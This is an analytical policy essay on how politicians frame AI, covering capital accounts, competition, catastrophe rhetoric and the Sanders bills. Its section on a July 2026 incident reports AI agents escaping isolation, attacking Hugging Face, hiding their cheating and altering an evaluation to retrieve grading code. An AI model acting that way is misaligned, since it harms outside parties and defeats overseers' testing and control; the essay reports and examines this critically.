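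One way to reduce these risks is to give the shares to citizens without giving officials votes. Anthropic has proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", and Growiec and his colleagues favor a similar policy, universal basic capital, in which everyone receives a right to part of the income from capital. They add that people must not be able to sell this right, because poorer households would sell it and ownership would become concentrated again. The payment would grow with the capital stock, whereas a basic income paid in cash would have to be raised, and owners would have a reason to lobby against that. The policy deals with the complaint about money but not the one about power, because citizens would have no more influence over AI than before.

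### Competition and shared computing

Competition law can weaken a few firms without making the state an owner. If many companies offer similar AI, they have to cut prices, and more of the gain goes to customers. At a 2025 conference for smaller firms, Sen. Josh Hawley criticized the big technology companies' monopolistic tendencies and called for AI that would make blue-collar workers "more prosperous, more free", according to his office's *Hawley Calls for 'Liberty and Prosperity-Enhancing' Future at Tech Conference* (2025).

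The usual objection to breaking up AI companies is that only a few can afford to train the most capable models, and the pieces might be too small to build the next one. Regulators have milder options, such as blocking mergers or requiring the owners of data centers to sell computing to rivals on equal terms. They would also need to look beyond the famous AI companies, because if chips are the scarce input, fierce competition between chatbot makers may move the profits to whoever makes and owns the chips.

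Shared computing is the most readily available remedy for developing countries. VnEconomy (2026) reports that India's national program has already installed thousands of AI chips and rents them out cheaply so that small companies can use them. According to CADE, civil society groups at the Geneva dialogue proposed a global version, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. It would give researchers in developing countries access to a network of public computing centers.

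Public computing can also lead to favoritism, since officials may give scarce chips to friends or politically useful companies. Open competitions with published results would help. So would vouchers that let researchers rent computing wherever they liked, although most of that money would go to the same large firms. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a one-time grant doesn't last.

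Governments that buy AI chips still depend on the countries that make them. The data center bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would ban American exports of AI computing equipment to countries without safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. It is meant partly to stop a race to eliminate jobs, but it could also deny poor countries that have not yet passed such laws the computing power that Guterres wants to help them buy.

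## Catastrophe as the problem

The data center bill also makes safe AI a condition for resuming construction. Announcing the bill with Sen. Bernie Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society" in a statement published by his office. The phrase could refer to an engineered plague, a national blackout or machines that nobody can switch off. Leaders who use the catastrophe framing often mention all of these together, although a policy that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

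### Weapons, vital services and loss of control

Some catastrophes would begin with a person using AI to do harm, for example to design a virus. Even an obedient AI no smarter than people could make this possible by supplying knowledge the person lacks. Pre-release testing suits this danger well, because specialists can ask a model for help with a dangerous virus under controlled conditions, and the company can block such requests before releasing it. A licensing system goes further and lets government decide who may build or sell such models. Neither helps much once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. Governments therefore also need defenses outside the AI industry, such as rules requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders.

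Hospitals, banks and power grids could fail because hackers used AI to attack them, an AI system made a mistake, or a technician rushed a repair. A hospital that can run on paper records for a day has some protection against all of these, as well as against storms. Much of the remedy therefore depends on hospitals, banks and utilities.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend, and people can't correct or stop it. Testing before release is a weaker defense against this danger, because the system could do damage inside the company before release or behave well only while examiners are watching. People who take this danger seriously usually want government to act earlier, through a license to train a system, a pause in training or a ban. They also tend to want a treaty, since a system that escaped control in one country would not stay there.

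A pause makes sense to people who think nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe but somebody may find out. A permanent ban makes sense only to people who are more pessimistic about finding a way, or who think nobody should build such systems even if they could do it safely.

### Sunak, the Bletchley Declaration and Harris

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, distinguished the misuse of AI from the loss of control over it in a speech on October 26, 2023. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists and criminals could use it. He said humanity might lose control of AI completely, but only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". This was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", he added, but the consequences would be so serious that governments had to prepare.

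Sunak proposed a mild remedy. Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, because companies should not be "marking their own homework", but the government would not rush to regulate. He asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Sanders later treated the same lack of understanding as a reason to stop.

On November 1, at the summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The phrase "deliberate or unintentional" covers both misuse and loss of control. The United States and China both signed, which is good evidence that the danger was respectable enough for rival governments to name together. The declaration did not assign blame, and it committed the signatories only to cooperate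 on research and policy.

Kamala Harris, then the U.S. vice president, gave a speech at the American embassy in London the same day. She accepted that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks could endanger humanity's existence, and then described harms AI was already causing. If a faulty algorithm causes an old man to lose his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and about a young father whom police wrongly jail because of biased facial recognition.

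Harris had changed the meaning of "existential" from the end of the species to the ruin of one life. One objection is that a court can free the father and compensate him, while nobody can reverse an extinction. But his imprisonment has actually happened, and the extinction may never happen. The two meanings also call for different policies. An appeals process for insurance decisions could help the old man, and testing models for dangerous biology could help prevent bioweapons, but neither policy would address the other harm. President Joe Biden had signed an order two days earlier that addressed both kinds of harm, so governments don't always have to choose. Researchers have tested by experiment whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

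### Sanders's letter to the companies

By the summer of 2026 Sanders was using much stronger language. On August 10 he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta that their companies were losing control of AI, "with potentially cataclysmic results" (Sanders, 2026). He cited two recent events that concern different dangers.

Sanders cited the news that AI had been used "for the first time ever to create new viruses" and warned that in the wrong hands this could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions. It may not have been the first time, because *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) had already reported working viruses with AI-written genomes. Those viruses infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The experiment showed that AI can help design a virus, but a weapon would also require a laboratory, a virus that spreads between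 people and a way to release it. This is a reason to test models and screen DNA orders, but it is poor support for the claim that companies are losing control of AI, because the scientists were in full control of theirs.

The other event, a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, fits that claim much better. Sanders added that Anthropic and Meta had since reported similar escapes.

He then held the companies to their own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop if a model reached a "critical" level of danger and they could not make it safe. "That moment is here," Sanders wrote. He also quoted the head of the CIA comparing AI models to "digital nuclear weapons".

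Each company defines and assesses for itself the "critical" thresholds in these promises, and a vivid comparison from the CIA can't show that a model has crossed one. But Sanders has found a real flaw in the promises, because the company that would lose money by stopping also decides whether it has to stop. He noted that scientists at the same companies had recently asked for an international "pause button". They wanted governments to be able to stop development if necessary, whereas Sanders wanted the companies to stop at once.

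### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident is the best evidence that leaders have for the danger of losing control of AI. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which it believed it had isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

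Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score them. The incident matters because either aim is mundane. According to the argument about loss of control, a system trained to do well at a task may break rules, hide what it is doing and resist interference if this helps it succeed, even if it doesn't hate people. Large numbers of the agents broke rules and concealed their cheating.

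Sanders's office also quotes messages that investigators found, including "We should obey collective" and "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These are chilling but weaker evidence than the break-in, because the agents sent tens of thousands of messages and anyone could pick out a few frightening ones. Language models also learn to write from human texts, which include a lot of science fiction.

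OpenAI had also assigned these agents to hacking tasks, so their behavior is weaker evidence of what an agent that books flights would do. About 500 of the 1,200 didn't join the attack, though some may have lacked the opportunity. The company lost control temporarily, whereas the catastrophe framing is about losing it permanently. The incident shows that one leading company failed to keep its agents isolated and didn't notice quickly, but not that agents could defeat a determined attempt to shut them down.

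In a related incident on July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved its private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). This incident is more troubling for anyone who relies on testing. Pre-release testing assumes that the examiner controls the test, so a good result proves little if agents can alter it.

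OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The state's case is similar to one over a chemical leak, and agreeing with it doesn't require believing that AI could cause human extinction. Sanders thought the same event justified a new federal department and a ban.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

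Sanders announced the bill on September 3 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and they introduced it on September 23. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe its main provisions:

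- Nobody may ever build or deploy artificial superintelligence in the United States.
- Work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more calculations, stops at once. It may resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has a full staff and has set clear rules.
- After the pause, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It must submit its plans before development and get approval before release.
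- The department works with the State Department to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence.

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a government dissolves them. According to the sponsors' September 3 announcement, the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

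The bill combines a ban, a pause, licensing, pre-release testing and a treaty. How strict it is depends mostly on its definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that equals humans in most mental work. If he was right, the summary's definition would have outlawed a product already on sale.

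The later bill text, as Stan reports it, requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This is narrower, but how strict it is depends on which humans the department uses for comparison. Beating the average adult at most mental tasks is far easier than beating the best specialist in each.

The bill also counts as superintelligence any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for this ability directly, so officials would have to test for parts of it. Casar pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. The weapons item brings misuse into a bill that is mainly about loss of control. The deception item could cover far more systems than the sponsors suggest,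 because researchers have found existing models deceiving people in tests.

The threshold for the pause is easier to apply because it is a number, 10^25 calculations. A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much computing to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The pause would therefore stop companies from training new models at a scale the industry passed years ago. It would leave most specialized software alone, including systems like the one that read mammograms in the Swedish trial.

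Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Such guidelines might have helped a careless company in July, but a company willing to take the risk could ignore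 them.

### A "national emergency" and the November outages

On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can legally declare one. No vote followed, and Sanders's bill had not advanced since September. But Democrats had won both chambers in the November midterms, and he planned to bring the bill back in January. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, describes the speech as preparation for a political fight over human survival before the 2028 presidential election.

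Sanders also cited recent technology failures as evidence, saying they might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, health care, transportation, water and electricity (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country.

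*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Officials could still find a connection, and some lawmakers want Trump to restore a federal board that used to review major cyber incidents. So far, the outages show only that a modern country depends on systems that can fail for ordinary reasons.

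The NSA's outage has one indirect link to AI. Models have become good at finding security flaws, so organizations are rushing to fix their software before attackers exploit them, and rushed fixes can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the outage on such a fix. This is a real harm from AI, but pausing new models would not remove it, because the models that find the flaws already exist. More time to test fixes and better backup systems would help more.

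Sanders's claim about the outages is hard to call false because he said "may". But he mentioned them just before warning that AI could escape human control, so a listener could easily take them as a first sign of that happening.

### "I would rather be safe than sorry"

Sanders conceded in the speech that the experts' fears might turn out to be "misplaced". He said he would rather be safe than sorry. The saying compresses a longer argument, most of which he left unstated:

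1. Advanced AI has a real chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be so large, and so hard to reverse, that even a small chance matters.
3. Pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence would cost much less than the catastrophe.
4. The pause and the ban would make the catastrophe less likely.
5. No cheaper policy would do nearly as well.

Sanders said he was "not an expert" and relied on others' authority to argue that the danger is real, citing Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Amodei, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 scientists. Critics reply that talk of doom is advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. That may explain why some executives talk this way, but it doesn't explain why Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, or why some employees want their own projects banned. The speakers' motives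 also don't affect whether the warning is true.

Experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, and some of the warnings are narrower than they sound. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps improving itself without limits. His warning supports limits but does not rule out control once they are in place.

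The size of the catastrophe is the least disputed part of the argument, but it can be used to justify opposite policies. If any chance of extinction justified any measure, a government would also have to speed up AI development in case the world needed AI to stop a plague that could cause extinction. A sensible version of the argument has to compare the probability that AI causes a catastrophe with the probability that it prevents one.

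#### Forgone benefits

The main objection to the claim about costs is that delay causes harm, an argument from the promise framing. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs", but a breakthrough that needs a more capable model would have to wait.

The case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, which is different from how large that risk is. Suppose a one-year pause would cause a million deaths by delaying treatments. If it lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million of the world's 8 billion people on average, far more than would die from the delay. If it lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it would save 800,000, fewer than would die from the delay. A leader who thinks the chance of extinction is 20%, but that a pause would not change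 it, therefore has no reason to support a pause on these grounds, while one who puts the chance at 1% and thinks a pause would halve it has a very strong reason.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well, which is a problem for both sides. Those who oppose a pause because of its cost are also assuming that it would reduce the risk only slightly.

#### Enforcement

A law that nobody can enforce would cost a lot and do little to reduce risk. The bill has good reason to count the calculations used in training, because large training projects are fairly easy to find. They need thousands of specialized chips from a few manufacturers and use as much electricity as a town.

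But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount required halved every year, a system that takes 10^25 calculations today would take a tenth as many after a little over three years, and would fall below the threshold. The department could lower the number, but it would then have to watch many more companies, and eventually universities and hobbyists. Supporters can fairly answer that a law doesn't have to stop everyone. If it delayed superintelligence by ten years, researchers would have that much longer to learn how to control it.

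#### Rivals who do not stop

According to Cappelletti, one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China would keep developing AI. A pause by the more careful developers could increase the danger. Suppose superintelligence has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful country builds it first and a 20% chance if a careless one does. If the careful country has a 70% chance of being first, the overall risk is 9.5%. If it pauses alone and its chance falls to 40%, the overall risk rises to 14%. But if researchers use the delay to halve the risk from each country's system, and the careless country adopts what they learn, the overall risk falls to 7%. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a pause would produce safety methods that rivals would use.

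Sanders's answer is diplomacy. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been wise enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is encouraging because the two governments distrusted each other and still agreed to inspections. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a similar agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". However, Reagan kept building missiles until he had a treaty. The Sanders bill would stop American development before diplomats sought agreements, which would leave them less to offer in negotiations. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry object to a pause on these terms. But Sanders's office cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as leaders who would back a pause or slowdown if other countries did the same.

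The length of the pause matters too. In the racing model, a leading country can use part of its lead to work on safety without falling behind. But the bill's pause has no end date, and new agencies take time to open and write rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A pause of two and a half years could easily use up an American lead.

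The objection also depends on China's leaders wanting to race whatever the danger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that gives some reason to doubt this, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

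A party journal prints such claims deliberately, so Chinese officials now have official backing to raise the subject. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency had said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system. But the essay doesn't commit the government to any action. The party may be using it to justify tighter control over Chinese companies, or to make the United States look reckless after Trump rejected international rules. American diplomats could find out whether China is serious by proposing inspections that both sides would have to accept.

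#### Cheaper policies

Sanders said little about whether milder measures would be enough. He pointed out instead that governments investigate an unsafe toy and close a restaurant that makes its customers sick. In both cases officials act after someone has been hurt, and they don't ban toys or restaurants. Casar's comparison, that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", is closer to what the bill would do, because a food truck needs a permit before it serves anyone. But his example supports licensing and inspection, and doesn't show whether a permanent ban is necessary.

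To defend the ban, Sanders would have to argue that the department could not safely license superintelligence even with good rules. He came closest to this in September, when he asked whether people wanted to develop something that "could act independently of human control". If that is what superintelligence means, few would say yes. But the bill would also forbid a system that is far more capable than people and still does as they ask, and that part of the ban is harder to defend.

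### Critics who reject the diagnosis

Trump rejects the argument's first premise, as he made clear at the UN with his comparison to global warming. He also said he was not worried about the November outages, and the evidence so far supports him. But the absence of a cyberattack in November has no bearing on whether OpenAI or its rivals can keep control of more capable agents.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers described AI that would become conscious or fear its own death without explaining how this could happen. Others calculated tipping points from assumptions that nobody can check. Few discussed who owns the data centers, which institutions depend on AI or who could intervene.

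The reviewers stress that such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They want to shift attention from the worst imaginable outcome to the conditions it would require. This is useful advice for politicians. A leader who fears that AI could seize a power grid should be able to say who would connect it to the grid, why, and whether anyone could disconnect it. The answers often lead to an ordinary safety rule that would be worth having anyway.

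Their critique has limits. They searched for papers in September 2024, nearly two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved no conscious machine and happened on real computers. They also included only papers from two academic databases, and much of the technical work on controlling AI appears elsewhere. The danger could be large even if the arguments for it are weak. The July break-in does illustrate their point about conditions, because it depended on how OpenAI had set up and monitored its test.

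Bareis and his colleagues also think the framing diverts political effort from present harms and from the power of large technology companies. Sanders does not fit this view well, because he attacks that power in almost every speech about extinction.

### Threats, risks and exceptional powers

When Sanders used the word "emergency", he was attempting what political scientists call securitization. This means presenting something as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy, force or the suspension of normal rules. A speaker has to name something valuable that is in danger and persuade an audience. According to the theory, the attempt succeeds if the audience accepts the danger as a reason to go beyond normal politics, whether or not the danger is real. In Sanders's case, the Senate has not accepted it.

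Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 25 American statements about AI from government bodies, technical experts and the media. They separated threat language, which names a direct danger or an enemy and demands urgent action, from risk language, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions. They then marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each occurred and which occurred together.

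Two official documents show the contrast most clearly. In Biden's 2023 order on AI, 20.3% of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.6% concerned military matters. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, 3.3% concerned regulation and 10.7% concerned military matters, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The researchers suggest that an institution's job shapes its language, since a security commission looks for enemies and a White House has to run many agencies.

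Across all 25 statements, "regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. "Risk" was much more common overall, but regulation also came up more often per mention, at about 58 times per 1,000 mentions of "risk" and 18 per 1,000 mentions of "threat". Military matters came up at nearly the same rate with both words. "Adversary" occurred with military matters 18 times and with regulation once, so on these counts, talk of an enemy distinguishes the military statements more than the word "threat" does.

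The researchers chose the statements, and one long report can dominate the totals, so the counts describe these documents better than American politics as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk management leads to more lasting and cooperative policy. Their argument is reasonable, but the counts can't show this because they measure words, not policies.

Speakers also differ in whom they want to protect. Most of the expert statements referred to humanity, while national security documents referred to the United States. Protecting one country can also protect others. If the US government makes companies stop their models from helping people make bioweapons, or guard those models against Chinese theft, terrorists everywhere find it harder to get dangerous tools. But a government that sees AI mainly as a way to defeat a rival has a reason to build faster. In an extreme case, it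 might attack the rival's data centers to avoid falling behind. Trump's "whoever wins" and Sanders's warning about extinction both present AI as a matter of survival, but they support opposite policies.

Many of the remedies don't need this language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Biden's order made developers report on their training and testing, much as governments already require drug companies and aircraft makers to do. They think people would probably have to accept AI as a security threat before government could register, monitor and control every powerful model. The Sanders bill comes close to that system, which helps explain why Sanders speaks of an emergency rather than product safety.

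The risk in doing so is that emergency powers belong to the president, who may not share his aims. Declaring an emergency gives a president access to more than 100 special powers under various American laws. On January 20, 2025, Trump declared a national emergency over energy, partly because new technology would need more electricity, and used it to build power supplies faster.

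## How one speech joins several dangers

On February 25, 2026, nine months before he called AI a national emergency, Sanders gave a Senate speech, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026), that covered far more than extinction. He moved from job losses and the motives of billionaires to the meaning of work, children, loss of control and the environment, and then proposed a ban on new data centers as a single remedy for all of them.

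### The speech in order

Sanders opened with the scale of the change, citing Demis Hassabis, who expects the AI revolution to be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders concluded that it would have 100 times the impact. This is a mistake, because the total impact would be ten times as large, while the amount of change people live through each year would be 100 times as large. That pace is still alarming because it would leave workers and governments very little time to adapt.

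He also cited METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. That proved too slow, and by November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

The rest of the speech falls into six parts:

| Part | Problem | Cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
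| Billionaires' motives | The richest people gain even more wealth and power | Their desire for both | The size of their investments | Time to make AI benefit workers |
| Jobs | Workers lose their jobs and find no others | Companies that want to replace workers in general | Five quotations from industry leaders, one from OpenAI's charter, a report about Amazon, two studies | Time to make AI benefit workers |
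| Meaning of work | People lose their purpose and their contact with others | Job losses | Common experience | None of its own |
| Children | Teenagers befriend AI and grow isolated | The companies behind social media | One poll, and the record of social media | None of its own |
| Loss of control | AI escapes its makers | Developers do not understand what they build | Geoffrey Hinton and unnamed researchers | Time to make AI safe |
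| Electricity and water | Data centers strain the environment and raise bills | The computing that AI needs | One Meta site in Louisiana | A halt to building, and time to write rules |

In the part on jobs, Sanders relied mainly on quotations from industry leaders. Elon Musk said that "AI and robots will replace all jobs", and Bill Gates said that humans "won't be needed for most things". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expected AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Sanders also quoted Dario Amodei twice, and he quoted OpenAI's charter on its goal of building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

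Quoting executives is shrewd, because a listener who distrusts Sanders may still believe Musk about Musk's own plans. The quotations are good evidence of what the companies are trying to do, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed, since executives who need investors have a reason to predict success. Suleyman's forecast at least has a deadline, which will pass by about August 2027.

A statement can also move easily from one framing to another. Musk's next sentence was "Working will be optional", which he could offer as a promise of plenty. Sanders read it as a threat and asked how people with no income would feed their families. Both men expect machines to replace human work, but they disagree about who will own what the machines produce.

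Sanders also pointed to his staff's figure of nearly 100 million lost jobs, which was not based on a count of actual workers. He also cited the 16% relative fall in young people's employment that *Canaries in the Coal Mine* found by counting actual workers.

Outside the part on jobs, Sanders hardly quoted the industry. He questioned the billionaires' motives by asking whether they were investing to help people who struggle to pay for groceries, and answered, "Maybe, but I don't think so." He is probably right that they want to make money, but that doesn't show that their products are harmful, since companies also make insulin for profit. Their motives matter more for choosing a remedy, because a listener who accepts his claim will put little trust in voluntary promises.

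Sanders also said that doctors, janitors and snowplow operators all need to feel useful and that people make friends through their jobs. If so, even a generous government check would be an inadequate remedy for layoffs, because workers would still lose something they valued.

On children, Sanders cited a Common Sense Media poll in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI for companionship and more than half did so regularly. "Regularly" could mean a few times a month, so the poll doesn't show that half of teenagers depend on a chatbot. He also asked whether parents should trust "these very same companies" after 20 years of social media. That is a fair question about Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not build those social networks.

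On loss of control, he relied on Hinton and on researchers who had told him that companies were building the plane while flying it. He said that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion calculations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), about the number of grains of sand on Earth. An octillion is more than 100 million times a common estimate for the world's beaches, 7.5 quintillion grains. The mistaken comparison doesn't affect his argument that even the developers can't fully explain how their models reach decisions. He said AI could already lie, cheat and blackmail, but gave no examples. The break-in at Hugging Face, which would have been one, happened five months later.

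The last danger he named was environmental. Meta was building a data center the size of Manhattan that would use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes, though he gave no figure for its water use.

Sanders then said that a moratorium would give the country time to work out how to make AI safe and beneficial to workers without harming the environment or raising electricity bills. He did not claim that stopping construction would achieve any of these things directly.

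### From the speech to the bill

A month later Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill he had promised. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from starting new AI data centers, finishing those they had already begun, or upgrading those they were running. The halt would apply to any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also apply to sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes, if they have the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips often need. Existing sites could stay open, but replacing their old chips with better ones would probably count as an upgrade.

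The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws to:

- have the federal government approve AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public
- stop new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, let affected communities reject them, deny them subsidies and make them create union jobs.

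One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. But Congress could repeal the act at any time without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress can't bind the next. The list therefore serves more as a public statement of the sponsors' terms for letting construction resume than as a legal test.

The conditions match the speech fairly well on jobs, wealth, safety and electricity. They cover children only if officials decide that a chatbot companion threatens a family's "health and well-being". Sanders had also said that AI would threaten democratic institutions and change warfare, but the conditions mention neither. Approval before release would also miss any model that a company uses only in its own laboratories.

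The sponsors relied on industry leaders even more heavily in the bill than Sanders had in the speech. The bill's findings list ten people who have warned of, or whose plans illustrate, "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. Hinton is the only one who doesn't run or own a large business or a major part of one. The sponsors state the personal fortunes of five of the others, starting with Musk's $826.6 billion. Six of the ten entries include a forecast that AI will replace workers or a plan to replace them, so the sponsors place job losses under the same heading as Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out".

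A second list cites people who have called for regulation or a pause. It matches the bill less closely than it seems to, because none of the people or statements on it calls for a halt to building data centers. The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wanted to prohibit superintelligence. Hassabis and Amodei would slow down if other countries did too.

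Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, with nine cosponsors, and changed her summary of the safety condition. The March announcement referred to products that threaten "the future of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her House office, replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". The change may have been meant to win over colleagues who find talk of extinction embarrassing. But she kept her line about "existential harm" in the same release, so it may have been ordinary editing.

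### How well one halt fits six diagnoses

A halt on data center construction addresses the complaint about electricity better than it addresses the other dangers. It would keep new data centers from using power and water, and neighbors wouldn't have to wait for Congress to write further rules. But the effect on bills would vary by region.

The halt would delay more capable AI without stopping it. Suppose developers' computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and better methods triple what they get from each chip each year. Their effective computing power then grows by a factor of 7.5 a year, so a thousandfold increase takes about 3.4 years. If the halt froze the supply of chips but methods kept improving at the same rate, the same increase would take about 6.3 years. The three extra years could be very valuable to AI safety researchers, but developers could shorten the delay by moving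 chips from serving customers to training new models.

It would do less about jobs in the short run, because employers could keep replacing people with existing models. Scarce computing might make those models more expensive to use, which would slow the replacement somewhat. Teenagers could keep talking to their chatbots, which run on servers already in place.

The halt could worsen inequality. It would not redistribute owners' existing gains, and it would make existing data centers more valuable by keeping out new ones. Some of the "oligarchs" Sanders named own a great many chips and could benefit from a shortage. A company that rents out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour would earn an extra $10,000 every hour if the shortage pushed the price to $3.

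Sanders could reply that the moratorium is meant to force a bargain. Companies that dislike regulation now benefit when Congress does nothing. Under a moratorium, those that want to build would need Congress to pass a law, so they would have a reason to accept terms on safety, wages and taxes that they now resist. This is the best argument for applying one remedy to so many problems. But the companies with the most computing power would be under the least pressure, because they could keep using their existing sites while smaller rivals urged Congress to act.

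The bill's export ban would add to the pressure. Few if any countries would qualify for American AI hardware at first, since the United States itself has not passed the laws the bill would require of them. But in March the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a story PBS published as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

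### Lists, culprits, ladders and conditions

Sanders joined his dangers in several ways at once, and other politicians often rely on just one of them.

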